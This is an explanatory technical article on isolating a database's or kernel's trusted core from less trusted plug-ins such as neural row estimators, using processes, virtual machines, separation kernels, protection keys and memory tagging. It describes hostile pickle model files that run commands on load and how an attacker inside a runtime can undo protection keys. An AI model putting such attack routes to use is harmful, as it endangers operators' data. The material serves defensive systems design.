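# Isolating a trusted core from less trusted software that contains learned models

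## What is separated from what, and why?

In operating systems and databases, isolation means running software so that its faults cannot damage the software around it. Engineers first used it to keep users of a shared computer out of one another's data, and later to stop device drivers, plug-ins and downloaded code from harming the systems that load them. This code now includes learned models, which predict how long a disk request will take, estimate the size of a query's result or, as agents, issue commands. The hand-written system around a model must keep working, with its data intact, when the model fails.

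PostgreSQL, an open-source database server, is a small, concrete example. Suppose a server holds a table of American addresses, and a user asks for the rows where the city is Washington and the state is DC. Before the search begins, a part of the server called the planner has to choose a method for finding those rows. The choice depends on how many rows match, which the planner has to estimate because they haven't been counted yet. If it expects a handful, it can fetch them one at a time through an index. If it expects a large share of the table, reading straight through is faster.

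PostgreSQL's manual page *Statistics Used by the Planner* describes the conventional way to estimate how many rows match a query. The server periodically samples its tables and keeps a summary of each column, such as a list of the most common values. These summaries are approximate even when they are up to date. When a query has two conditions, the planner normally treats them as independent and multiplies the fraction of rows that match each one. This gives a poor estimate for addresses where the city is Washington and the state is DC, because practically every address in DC is also in Washington. In the manual's sample data, the product is 0.0027% of the rows, while the true share is about 0.35%. In a table of one million rows, the planner would estimate 27 matches when there are nearly 3,500. An administrator can have the server collect joint statistics for a chosen pair of columns, but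 there are far too many combinations to cover them all.

A neural network can learn such correlations from the data or from past queries. *Is it Bigger than a Breadbox* (2025) says that deep-learning estimators predict row counts better than the built-in rules, but that their overhead has kept them out of practical use. An operator can still try one without rewriting the server, because a plug-in may augment the planner or even replace it, according to PostgreSQL's *Loadable plugin infrastructure for monitoring the planner*. The plug-in attaches at points called hooks, passes the query's conditions to the network, and gives the planner the network's estimate in place of the usual one. The hooks are part of the server and change with it. PostgreSQL's release notes (2026) for version 19, released on 19 November, record that one optimizer hook was removed and another was added in a better place.

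In this example, the *trusted core* consists of the planner, the code that executes queries and the code that manages storage. This conventional code owns the data, and every guarantee depends on it. The *shared state*, which many users depend on at once, includes the table pages, the buffer pool (the in-memory cache of those pages), the catalogs that describe the tables and the log the server uses to recover after a crash. The *learned component* is the network and the runtime that loads and executes it. This is one kind of *less trusted component*, which is any code, learned or not, whose failure the system is designed to survive.

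### Kernel mode, user mode and virtual memory

Keeping two programs apart on one machine requires support from the processor. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains this by starting with a bare computer and adding hardware between the processor and the memory. A register in that hardware holds the lowest address the running program may use and the number of locations beyond it that the program may use. The hardware blocks every access outside that range.

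This protects nothing if any program can set the register to any value. The processor therefore allows changes to the register only while an additional bit, the privileged state bit, is on. Only one program, the supervisor, runs with the bit on. Other programs can turn it on only through an instruction that, in the same step, transfers control to the supervisor at a fixed location. A user program can therefore request a privileged service, but its own code never runs with the bit on.

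The supervisor is now called the *kernel*, the innermost part of the operating system. The two settings of the bit are *kernel mode* and *user mode*, and a *system call* is a request that enters the kernel through the fixed door. *Virtual memory* has replaced the single range of addresses with a private set for each program. The hardware translates these addresses into real memory locations using a *page table*, a map that the kernel maintains. Each page on the map can have its own permissions, such as read-only. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, observed that a memory location missing from a program's map is protected because the program cannot even name it. A program running with its own map is a *process*.

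PostgreSQL runs in user mode as a group of processes that share the memory holding the buffer pool. The kernel keeps other programs out of that memory, but not PostgreSQL's own plug-ins. A plug-in loaded into a server process uses the same memory map as the planner, so the hardware cannot distinguish between them.

### Protection domains

These arrangements are based on the *protection domain*, a set of access rights to memory and other resources under which a piece of code runs. Lampson described domains with a matrix in which each row is a domain, each column is an object such as a file or a process, and each cell lists what that domain may do to that object. The simplest case has two rows, kernel mode and user mode. IBM's OS/360 MVT had one supervisor domain and at most 15 user domains, because the memory hardware used four-bit keys.

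*SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a review of 211 research efforts on dividing programs into compartments, defines a domain in terms of code, as the largest set of computing units with identical permissions. By that definition, the plug-in inside the PostgreSQL process has no domain of its own, however its source files are organized. If the operator moves the network into a separate process, the network gets its own row in the matrix. That row can contain only the rights to read the weights file and to receive questions and send replies on a single channel. A domain with such a short, explicit list of rights is called a *sandbox*.

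Separate domains must still exchange requests and answers, and each transfer is a *crossing*. Lampson analysed crossings in an idealised system where processes share nothing and only send messages. The caller sends its parameters and waits. The receiver's own code determines where it picks up the message, so the caller cannot jump to an arbitrary point inside it. The system stamps each message with the sender's name, so the name cannot be forged. The caller is safe even if the receiver never replies, provided it has arranged for a reliable third process to send a wake-up message after a set time. If the wake-up arrives before the reply, the caller can take corrective action. A planner does this when it waits a few milliseconds for the network and then turns to PostgreSQL's own statistics. The conventional method it turns to is the *fallback*.

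### The reference monitor and least privilege

Something has to compare each attempted access with the matrix. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, called it the *reference monitor*. The study came from a panel that advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer, when any of them might be hostile and able to write programs. A reference monitor checks every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what it may do. For the mechanism that carries out the checks, Anderson set these requirements:

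- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Requiring the mechanism to be small supports the other two requirements. If the mechanism is too large to examine, nobody can establish that it works in all cases, so there is no basis for calling the system secure.

Anderson applied this standard to a system then in service, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware bounds check confined each user program to its own memory. However, programs had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the bounds check suspended, so the check was not always in force. The supervisor itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and penetration teams had already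 broken into it.

PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel are both much larger than GCOS III was, and both are too large to analyse completely. A designer can still keep the part between a model and the shared state small. The *trusted computing base* is everything, including hardware, that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Lefeuvre and colleagues find that it typically contains the processor and the runtime that enforces the boundaries, and in some designs also a compiler, the operating system kernel or further libraries. A neural network is poorly suited to the trusted computing base because its behaviour can rarely be analysed completely.

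The usual rule for what the matrix should grant is that every program should have the least privilege it needs to do its job. *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973) credits this rule to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Its example of a violation comes from ring zero, the most privileged layer of the Multics operating system, where any program that used pointers (variables holding memory addresses) could reach any data item in the layer. Certifying the code that shared out the processor therefore meant inspecting every other ring-zero program that used pointers, to verify that it could not touch the table of active processes. A C plug-in inside PostgreSQL creates the same burden, because anyone who vouches for the buffer pool must also read the plug-in and every library it loads.

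Saltzer and Schroeder later listed least privilege among eight design principles, arguing that it limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They also advised granting access by explicit permission instead of listing what to forbid. Forgetting to grant a permission causes a refusal that somebody soon notices, but access that nobody remembered to forbid can stay open for years. A row estimator takes in query conditions and returns one number, so it doesn't need a network connection or write access to any table.

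### Why the learned component is the less trusted side

A programmer can state what most hand-written functions should return for every input, and a reviewer can check the code against that specification. A trained network has no such specification, only a set of examples and a measure of average error. *Baihe* (Pfadler, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), a design that runs each PostgreSQL model in its own background process, describes the problems with using such a model in a database. The bounds on the model's error are hard to estimate, and its accuracy may collapse when the data move away from its training data. A failure may produce a different number and no error message. The model also depends on a large amount of other people's software: numerical libraries, code for graphics processors, a framework usually written in C++ and a layer of Python on top.

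Liu, Capol and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the drift in *SWatcher+*. They ran 3,000 queries of one type on PostgreSQL while sixty days' worth of changes to the data arrived in six batches. The queries took 1,088 seconds with a neural estimator that was never retrained, and 985 seconds when the true counts for the filtered tables replaced the network's estimates. Retraining after every batch reduced the query time to 1,014 seconds, but the retraining took 172 seconds, more than it saved.

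Learned models differ from conventional code only in degree. PostgreSQL's own estimates are also statistical, as Pfadler and colleagues point out, and the Washington example shows how far off they can be. But the error in that example comes from a known assumption, which an administrator can trace and correct with a command. The many layers of software beneath the model are ordinary code with ordinary bugs. Much of the danger to memory comes from those layers, because a table of weights cannot write to memory until a runtime acts on it.

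The core also has many ordinary bugs. PostgreSQL's notices list 5 security vulnerabilities fixed in February 2026, 11 in May and 28 in August. The November update fixed 52, according to Help Net Security's *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14* (2026), and most of those that let an attacker run code were memory errors or cases where the server treated a value as the wrong data type. Much of the rise is probably due to people searching harder for bugs. Robert Haas, a PostgreSQL developer quoted in Phoronix's *PostgreSQL 19 Running Behind Schedule Due To AI/LLM Burden*, blames the late release of version 19 on the number of bugs that people now find, many of them with AI tools.

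One of the February flaws was in a row estimator. AhnLab's *PostgreSQL Security Update Advisory* describes it as a missing check on the type of an input, in the hand-written estimating function of an extension for integer arrays. The flaw allowed arbitrary code execution, though no neural network was involved. So "trusted" means that the system relies on the code, not that anyone has proved it reliable.

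### Three kinds of failure

Memory isolation protects the server from stray writes and crashes in the network's runtime. If the runtime is inside the server process and writes past the end of an array, it may overwrite a cached table page, and the damage can reach the disk. If the runtime is in a separate process, the server's private pages are not mapped into its address space. The hardware stops the access, the kernel ends the process, and the planner falls back on its own statistics. Isolation does not protect memory that the two processes share, so if they exchange messages through it, the core has to check whatever it reads there.

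**A component can misuse rights it really holds.** Suppose the operator has given the estimator a database login so that it can collect training data. If the login can also delete rows, a bug or an attacker can delete them with ordinary commands, without crossing a memory boundary. A component can also misuse its access to the processor. Lampson counted taking more than a fair share of processor time among the harms that protection should prevent, along with altering and reading other people's data. He noted that a runaway process in the message system could waste resources even though it could do no damage. Least privilege and quotas reduce this kind of misuse but cannot eliminate it, because the component needs some rights to be useful. The core can also mistakenly use its own rights for the component. This is called a *confused deputy* problem, in which a less privileged program sends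 a request that leads a more privileged one to do something harmful on its behalf.

A network can send a valid but wrong answer, such as "27" when the true count is 3,500. Memory isolation doesn't prevent this, because the message has the right format, arrives on time, and comes from a component authorised to send it. Defending against the error requires checking the number or its consequences. A *guardrail* does this by pairing a run-time check with a corrective action.

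Even true counts are an uncertain standard for such a check. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, most queries ran about equally fast with the stale estimates and the true counts, and only about a tenth could run noticeably faster with the true counts. For three other types of query, using true counts for single tables slowed 16% to 33% of queries by at least 50 milliseconds each, because the planner combined those counts with assumptions about joins that were still wrong.

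The harm a model's wrong answer can do depends on what the system uses the answer for. Every plan that the planner considers returns the same rows, so a bad estimate slows queries on this server but leaves their results correct. If the same network decided which rows matched a query, its errors would give users wrong data, even if it ran in a separate process.

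## What damage do faults in unprotected code do?

When an operator loads a neural row estimator's runtime into a PostgreSQL process, bugs in the runtime can change the stored data as well as slow queries down.

### From a stray write to the disk

Suppose the runtime miscalculates the size of an array and writes past the end of it. The extra bytes replace a pointer stored next to the array, and the runtime then writes a number through the damaged pointer. The new address happens to be inside a page of customer accounts in the buffer pool. The processor allows the write because the server process has permission to change that page.

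PostgreSQL's *Notes About Shared Buffer Access Rules* describes two controls on access to a cached page: a pin count, which records that somebody is using the page, and a lock on the page's contents. Both are conventions that the hardware doesn't enforce. The stray write takes neither a pin nor the lock, and other sessions can read the altered account immediately.

The server writes a page back to disk only if some code has marked it *dirty*, meaning changed, and a stray write doesn't do that. If nothing else changes the page, the server eventually drops it from memory and later reads the intact copy from disk. But if another session updates any row on the page, the server will write out the whole page, including the stray number. Apache's *bufmgr.c*, which derives from PostgreSQL's code, delays that write until the server needs the memory for another page or reaches a checkpoint, when it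 flushes all dirty pages. PostgreSQL's *WAL Configuration* gives the default interval between checkpoints as five minutes.

PostgreSQL protects its pages with checksums by default. A checksum is a short number computed from a page's contents, so a later change to the contents will almost certainly produce a mismatch. The server updates the checksum when it writes a page and verifies it on every read, according to PostgreSQL's *Data Checksums*. The developers' notes in PostgreSQL's *Checksums* add that the server sets the checksum immediately before it flushes the page from the shared pool. By then the stray number is already in the page, so the damaged page gets a valid checksum and the server does not detect the error when it reads the page back. According to the notes, the checksums are meant to detect corruption by the input/output system.

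The recovery log can either preserve the damage or undo it. The first time anyone changes a page after a checkpoint, the server copies the entire page into the log. If the stray write came before that copy, the log also holds the wrong number, with its own valid checksum. Crash recovery will restore that number, and a standby server that replays the log will receive it. If the stray write came after the copy and the server crashes before the next checkpoint, recovery removes the wrong number because it starts from the clean copy and replays only the logged changes.

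A prompt crash can therefore be the better outcome. When a server process dies abnormally, PostgreSQL treats the shared memory as possibly damaged. A user's log in the PostgreSQL mailing-list thread *What to do when dynamic shared memory control segment is corrupt* shows the server ending every other session for that reason. By default, the server then reinitialises itself, as postgresqlco.nf's *restart_after_crash* explains. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, replied in the thread that this was fairly typical crash recovery. All users lose their connections and any unfinished transactions, but the server also discards the damaged buffer pool, which it would not do if a stray write caused no crash.

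An administrator can look for such damage later with PostgreSQL's *amcheck* module. It checks, for example, that the entries of an index are in order, because a search through a disordered index can return wrong answers. It can also compare a table with its indexes, which might expose the altered account if the changed column has an index. Without an index, a balance that has changed from 100 to 900 looks like any other balance. According to the manual, the module can prove that data is corrupted but can never prove that it is free of corruption, and there is no general method of repair.

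SQLite is a database library that runs inside the process of the application using it, so a stray pointer in the application can damage the library's data structures. According to SQLite's *How To Corrupt An SQLite Database File*, the application normally crashes before the file is harmed, but some application errors have instead made the library malfunction subtly and corrupt the file. The risk is greater when the application maps the file into memory, because a stray write to the mapped region changes the file directly.

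All code in a process also shares the process's open files, which are identified by small numbers. In 2013 this sharing damaged the main repository of Fossil, a version-control system. Some program had closed file number 2, the usual destination for error messages, and SQLite then opened the database and received that number. When a later bug produced an error message, the message overwrote part of the database. A check on memory addresses would not have prevented this, because no stray pointer was involved. Shared files also cause problems with locks on Unix-like systems. If a thread opens the database file without going through SQLite, even just to read it, and then closes it, the operating system cancels all the locks the process holds on that file. Two programs may then write to the database at once.

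### How often memory errors appear in databases

In *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) surveyed how common memory errors are before testing hardware that catches them. They collected 86,486 reports from the issue trackers of seven open-source databases, including MySQL, MariaDB, Redis and DuckDB, and 1,448 entries from the public CVE list of security vulnerabilities. The combined 87,934 reports date from 2015 to 2025. A language model classified each report three times. They counted a report as a memory-safety bug only if all three runs agreed, which left 6,859 reports (7.8%). The model also picked the main consequence of each bug.

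| Main consequence | Reports | Share of memory-safety reports |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 5,955 | 86.8% |
| Exhausted resources | 156 | 2.3% |
| Wrong query results | 141 | 2.1% |
| Corrupted data | 58 | 0.8% |
| Other listed consequences | 40 | 0.6% |
| None of the listed consequences | 509 | 7.4% |

Crashes are the most common result, but the 58 cases of corrupted data are probably an undercount. Each report has only one label, so a bug that crashed the server and also left a bad page behind may be counted as a crash. Crashes are also much easier to report, because they happen at a definite moment and often leave a trace of the faulty code. Somebody may notice a silently altered number only months later, with nothing to connect it to a memory error.

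The totals are also rough. Meignan--Masson and colleagues inspected a sample by hand but did not measure the model's accuracy against correctly labelled reports. They call the results motivating estimates and note that a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so agreement among three runs is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges. Memory errors make up 10.8% of the reports for MariaDB and only 2.9% for MySQL, although MariaDB began as a copy of MySQL's code. Part of the gap arises because MySQL hides security-sensitive reports.

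Microsoft and Google attribute about 70% of their security problems to memory errors, a figure that doesn't cover other bug reports. In Android, the share fell from 76% to 24% between 2019 and 2024 after Google introduced countermeasures. The database survey found no comparable decline, though its yearly figures are too uneven to establish a trend.

PostgreSQL appears only among the CVE entries. The survey also doesn't separate bugs in extensions from bugs in the databases' own code. It therefore gives an idea of what memory errors do in a database process, but not of how often a plug-in or a model's runtime causes them.

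### Drivers and other kernel extensions

When a PostgreSQL process crashes, the operating system keeps running and cleans up after it, but a fault in kernel mode can crash the operating system itself. Lim, Eyers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* that the core services, add-on modules and device drivers in Linux and Windows all run in a single protection domain. A bug in the driver for a minor device can therefore damage any of the kernel's tables.

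Version 6.4 of the Linux kernel has about 24 million lines of code, 98% of it in C, which doesn't check memory accesses. Researchers and developers found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in the kernel over five years. That count covers the whole kernel, not just drivers, but Lim and colleagues describe drivers and loadable modules as a major source of both errors and vulnerabilities. For example, a buffer overflow in the Linux driver for Marvell's Wi-Fi chips could let an attacker crash the machine or run any code with the kernel's full privileges.

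### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a fault in one kernel extension crashed Windows computers around the world. The extension was a driver in the Falcon sensor, a product that the security company CrowdStrike makes to monitor machines for attacks. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor files that describe new attack patterns, and the sensor's Content Interpreter compares those patterns with activity on the machine. The files did not contain a learned model. CrowdStrike stressed that they are configuration data, not code, in a statement that Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024) quotes.

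The fault was that the sensor supplied the interpreter with only 20 values for a new kind of pattern that had 21 fields, as CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains. CrowdStrike's validation program checked the files against 21. The mismatch went unnoticed for months because the tests and earlier files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that one of the two patterns released on 19 July had a specific value in that field. When the interpreter tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the array.

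The interpreter only read from the wrong place and overwrote nothing. But the invalid read happened inside the kernel, so Windows stopped the whole machine. If it had happened in an ordinary program, the kernel would have ended only that process. Microsoft's *Windows security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirms from crash reports that the failed read was in CrowdStrike's driver. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company and an outside reviewer concluded that attackers could not exploit the bug.

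Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage* reports that Microsoft counted over 4 million crashes on more than 2 million machines that day, including only machines that share crash reports with the company. The usual figure for all affected machines is 8.5 million, which Holwerda's *Microsoft is moving antivirus providers out of the Windows kernel* (2025) repeats from The Verge. Delta Air Lines alone estimated its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

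CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check on the number of fields when it compiles the sensor. The Hacker News (2024) reported that it also made the interpreter check array bounds at run time. The bounds check should stop out-of-bounds reads of this kind, whatever a future file contains. It doesn't protect against other bugs in the driver, which would still run with the kernel's privileges.

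Security companies use kernel drivers to see activity across the whole system, start early when the machine boots, run fast and resist tampering. In its analysis of the outage, quoted in TechYes' *Microsoft releases a technical dive into the CrowdStrike outage*, Microsoft suggested keeping only a minimal sensor in the kernel to collect data and enforce decisions. The rest of the product, including the code that parses content files, could run in user mode, where Windows can recover from a failure. Under that design, the same faulty file would probably have crashed only one process.

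After meeting with security vendors, Microsoft announced that it would build more features for security products that run outside the kernel, SecurityWeek reported. In June 2025, Microsoft was preparing a private preview of a platform for these products, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). David Weston, the Microsoft vice president responsible for operating-system security, told CRN in *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that the early version was closer to a minimum viable product. The platform was optional, so vendors could keep their kernel drivers.

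### The same risks in a learned component

A trained model is also a data file that native code interprets. A row estimator that takes 21 features of a query would have CrowdStrike's mismatch if its plug-in supplied only 20. If the model's runtime checks the length of its input, it returns an error to the plug-in, and the planner can use PostgreSQL's own statistics instead. If it doesn't check, it reads past the end of the array. That may crash the server process, or the runtime may treat the stray bytes as the missing feature and return a plausible but meaningless row count.

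Lim and colleagues distinguish between kernel extensions that are merely buggy, those whose bugs an attacker can exploit, and those written to do harm. A learned component can fail in all three ways. Its runtime may have an ordinary bug, an attacker may find an input that exploits that bug to run code, or the model file itself may be hostile. Hostile model files matter because people often download models trained by strangers.

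Some model files can run code as soon as a program loads them. Python's pickle format, which PyTorch has long used for saved models, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an instruction can call a function by name. An attacker can therefore write a file that calls a function to run operating-system commands. The commands run before the network makes any predictions, so testing the model's accuracy can't prevent the attack. Recent versions of PyTorch limit by default what a file can call.

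Other formats store only arrays of numbers and their shapes, which removes this route. The loader still has to read the shapes, reserve the right amount of memory and copy the numbers into it. If a file declares a small array but contains a large one, a C++ loader that relies on the declared size will write past the end of the memory it reserved. The stray write into the accounts page began this way.

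Hostile code that gets into a PostgreSQL process runs under the server's operating-system account, so it can read or overwrite the files of every table, including tables that the user who sent the query has no permission to see.

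## How does hardware keep less trusted code away from the core's memory?

The stray write reached the accounts page because the model's runtime was inside a PostgreSQL process and had all of that process's rights to memory. To stop such a write, the processor has to check the runtime's memory accesses against a narrower set of rights than the server has. Coarse mechanisms separate whole programs or whole machines, and switching between them is slow. Finer mechanisms separate parts of a single program, where switching can take little more time than a function call, but most need help from a compiler or leave gaps that hostile code can use.

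### Protection rings

Kernel mode and user mode are the simplest form of a scheme that Multics developed further. Multics divided memory into segments, blocks of varying length that each held a program or data. It arranged privileges in eight concentric rings, with ring zero at the centre. Each segment's descriptor stated which rings could read, write or execute it, and the processor checked this against the current ring on every access. A program in an outer ring could enter an inner one only at fixed entry points called gates.

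The first Multics machine had no hardware for protection rings, so the supervisor had to step in whenever a program crossed from one ring to another. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1971) describes a processor that let a call enter another ring and return without the supervisor's help. If a user program gave the supervisor the address of a buffer, the processor applied the user program's rights when the supervisor followed that address. This prevented a confused deputy problem, in which the program tricks the supervisor into overwriting the supervisor's own tables.

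Intel's x86 processors have four rings, but Windows and Linux use only ring 0 for the kernel and ring 3 for everything else. Rings are nested, so they can't protect two plug-ins from each other. The plug-in in the inner ring can reach the other's memory. The x86 page tables also have only one privilege bit, which treats rings 0, 1 and 2 alike, so a driver in ring 1 could still write to the kernel's pages.

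The x86 design once had segments too, but its 64-bit mode dropped them and left page tables as the only isolation mechanism (Burtsev, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023). Segments were faster. *Modern isolation mechanisms* (Burtsev, 2024) cites a 1995 measurement of 46 processor cycles for a switch between segments. A cycle is one tick of the processor's clock, about a third of a nanosecond at 3 GHz.

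### Page tables and separate processes

With page tables, the processor looks up the page, usually 4 kilobytes long, on every load, store and instruction fetch. A small cache holds recent address translations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Limitations and Opportunities of Modern Hardware Isolation Mechanisms* that this lookup runs in parallel with the processor's other work, so isolation adds essentially no overhead until a process has to communicate.

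Suppose the row estimator runs in its own process and the planner needs an estimate. A call through an ordinary pipe or socket goes as follows:

1. The planner writes the query's conditions into a message. It sends values and no pointers, because an address in the server's memory means nothing in the model's process.
2. The planner makes a system call. The processor enters kernel mode, and the kernel copies the message into a buffer of its own.
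3. The planner waits for a reply, with a time limit. The kernel saves the planner's registers and, if the model's process is to run on the same core, switches to that process's page table.
4. The kernel copies the message into the model process's memory and returns to user mode. The runtime evaluates the network.
5. The reply takes the same route back, with two more copies. The planner checks that the number is within the possible range and uses it.

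The two processes can avoid most of the copying by sharing a page. But the planner then has to copy the reply into private memory before checking it, because the model's process could otherwise change the number between the check and its use.

Copying takes little time for a row estimator, because a message with 21 features of 8 bytes each is only 168 bytes and the reply is a single number. Most of the communication time is the fixed time needed for the crossing, which Chen and colleagues put at 771 cycles on Intel processors and 818 on Arm for a highly optimised implementation. Linux's general-purpose pipes and sockets take longer. Even 771 cycles is far too many for software that handles network packets, which may spend less than 100 cycles on each packet.

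A query planner can tolerate much more overhead. For a query that joins ten tables, it might need the sizes of at most 1,023 combinations of tables. Requesting each size separately, at 771 cycles per request, would add about a quarter of a millisecond at 3 GHz. The plug-in could also put many requests in one message.

### Virtual machines

A separate process still depends on the kernel for isolation. If an attacker controls the model's runtime, a bug in any system call the process is allowed to make could give them access to the kernel and then the server's memory. A virtual machine puts a second kernel between the attacker and that memory. The model runs on a *guest* operating system, and a smaller program called a *hypervisor* controls the real hardware.

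Current processors usually do this with two sets of page tables. The guest kernel's tables translate a program's addresses into what look like real memory locations. The hypervisor's tables, which the guest cannot change, translate those into the actual locations. The processor applies both sets to every access, so even an attacker who has taken over the guest kernel cannot access memory outside the virtual machine. This setup requires the operator to run a second operating system, and messages take a longer path.

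The hypervisor in Nemati's thesis, *Secure System Virtualization* (2017), runs on Arm processors and lets the guest manage its own page tables within set restrictions. It was small enough for a formal proof that it isolates memory, and Nemati extended the proof down to the machine code. In one application, a monitor runs beside a Linux guest and prevents attackers from injecting code into the guest. The monitor can see everything in Linux, which cannot tamper with the monitor. Nemati also showed that guests can leak information through the processor's shared caches even when the page tables are correct.

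On some Intel processors, the VMFUNC instruction lets a program switch between hypervisor tables without entering the hypervisor. Narayanan and Burtsev (2023), in *The Opportunities and Limitations of Extended Page Table Switching for Fine-Grained Isolation*, find it attractive because it has low overhead and could isolate privileged kernel code, but warn that making the boundary secure requires many careful design decisions. Chen and colleagues consider VMFUNC a poor fit for components that communicate often, because the switch is still slow and the supporting software is complex.

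### The separation kernel

Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) proposed a stricter standard for partitions. Secure kernels of the time were meant to impose one policy on the whole system, but ordinary programs repeatedly needed exemptions. A print spooler, for example, had to run at the highest security classification to read everybody's files, but the policy then forbade it from deleting lower-classified files after printing them. Designers therefore gave the spooler special privileges, so a proof about the kernel alone no longer showed that the system was secure.

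Rushby proposed designing the system as if each component had its own computer, with wires only between components that need to communicate. A *separation kernel* then recreates this arrangement on one processor. To the software in each partition, which Rushby called a regime, the shared machine must be indistinguishable from a separate one. The kernel must provide the declared channels and no others, but unlike a hypervisor, it need not give each regime an exact copy of the hardware. The components, not the kernel, enforce any wider policy.

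One of Rushby's examples is a device that encrypts messages between a computer and a network. A "red" component handles the readable text, and a "black" component handles the network. The text has to pass through an encryption unit, but the two components also need a separate channel to exchange message headers in readable form. The red software is too large to verify, so a small program called a censor checks that everything on this channel looks like a legitimate header. A planner acts as a similar censor on a model's output if it accepts only a row count between zero and the largest possible result.

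The Secure User Environment, a working separation kernel, ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and occupied about 5,000 words of memory. It was this small because it did little, giving each regime a fixed block of memory and letting it keep the processor until it yielded. Rushby treated a regime that never yielded as a reliability problem rather than a security problem. A database also needs a timer that interrupts the model, because a model stuck in a loop would otherwise stop the server.

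The kernel also banned direct memory access, in which a device reads and writes memory without going through the processor. Such a device used real addresses, which bypassed the page protections. Models often run on graphics processors, which rely on direct memory access. Modern machines can restrict it with an IOMMU, a separate unit that checks the addresses devices use, if it is configured correctly.

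To prove that such a kernel works, Rushby first defined complete isolation between two regimes, RED and BLACK. Let *s* be the state of the real machine, and let RED(*s*) and BLACK(*s*) be the parts of that state that each regime can perceive. Suppose the machine performs an operation *op* for RED, and *op*ᴿ is the same operation on RED's imaginary private machine. The proof has to show two things:

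- RED(*op*(*s*)) = *op*ᴿ(RED(*s*)), so RED gets exactly the result that its own machine would have produced.
- BLACK(*op*(*s*)) = BLACK(*s*), so BLACK perceives no change at all.

Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation. Real regimes communicate, so Rushby added a step that "cuts the wires". If two regimes share a buffer, the proof replaces it with two unconnected buffers, one for each regime. If the regimes are then completely isolated, the shared buffer was the only channel between them.

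Aircraft manufacturers have used separation kernels to combine several functions on one processor, and the seL4 microkernel can run as a separation kernel. The US National Security Agency published requirements for these kernels in 2007 but withdrew them in 2011, explaining that meeting the requirements did not by itself give enough confidence in the larger system around the kernel.

### Memory protection keys

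Moving a model into another process or machine means rewriting each call as a message. Memory protection keys can instead restrict the runtime's memory access while it stays in the server's process. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Protection Keys*, each page-table entry has a four-bit key number, which allows 16 keys. A register in each processor core holds two bits for each key, one that blocks all access and one that blocks only writes. A load or store succeeds only if both the page's ordinary permissions and this register allow it. Intel's server processors have had the feature since the Skylake generation, and some Arm processors have a version of it.

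PostgreSQL could put its buffer pool under one key, its private memory under a second and the runtime's memory under a third. Before each call to the network, a short piece of trusted code would set the register to allow access only to memory under the third key, and it would restore the server's rights afterwards. The stray write to the accounts page would then cause a fault. Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured about 18 cycles for writing the register on an Intel server and about 448 for the system call that moves a page to a different key.

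A full crossing takes longer than the register write alone. Chen and colleagues found that a call and return took 156 to 162 cycles on an Intel laptop when it included saving and restoring the processor's extended registers, which neural networks use heavily. That figure excludes the change of access rights, which requires two writes to the key register at about 40 cycles each. Adding them would bring the total to around 240 cycles, less than a third of the time needed to cross between processes.

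**Protection keys prevent accidents much better than they prevent attacks.** Any code in the process can write the register, so an attacker who controls the runtime can restore the server's rights. Earlier designs prevented this by rewriting the program or by checking, at run time, every instruction that writes the register. Chen and colleagues combined the keys with another Intel feature, which limits where indirect jumps can land and keeps a protected copy of return addresses. On standard benchmark programs, the combination slowed execution by 0.4%, compared with 17.4% for confining the same kind of code purely in software. The keys don't restrict system calls either, so the plug-in could still open a table's file through the kernel.

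Sixteen keys are enough for a database with a few plug-ins but not for a cloud service that runs thousands of customers' programs in one process. *TME-Box* (Unterguggenberger, Lamster and colleagues, 2024) uses an Intel feature meant for encrypting virtual machines to create up to 32,768 domains, though actual processors may provide fewer keys than this maximum. The memory hardware encrypts each 64-byte line with one of many keys and stores a code that authenticates it. If a sandbox reads a line with the wrong key, the code doesn't match and the processor can raise an exception. A modified compiler ensures that each sandbox uses only its own key, so the compiler becomes part of the trusted computing base. TME-Box slowed programs by 5.2% when isolating only data and by 9.7% when isolating both data and code.

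### Memory tagging and capabilities

A key covers at least one page, which can hold many objects, while Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) works on blocks of 16 bytes. Each block has a 4-bit tag, and each pointer has a tag in its unused upper bits. When a program requests memory, the allocator typically chooses a random tag and puts it on both the blocks and the pointer. The processor compares the pointer's tag with the block's tag on loads and stores, and reports a fault if they differ. When the program frees the memory, the allocator changes the tag on the blocks, so old pointers no longer match.

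MTE has only 16 tags, so a bad pointer sometimes has the right one by chance. In tests by Meignan--Masson and colleagues, with 200 runs for each kind of bug, MTE caught 89% of accesses outside an object's bounds and 88% of accesses to freed memory. It can't detect an overflow from one field to another within the same object. On Linux it also doesn't cover files mapped into memory, which some databases use for their stored data, and only Android supports it fully for local and global variables.

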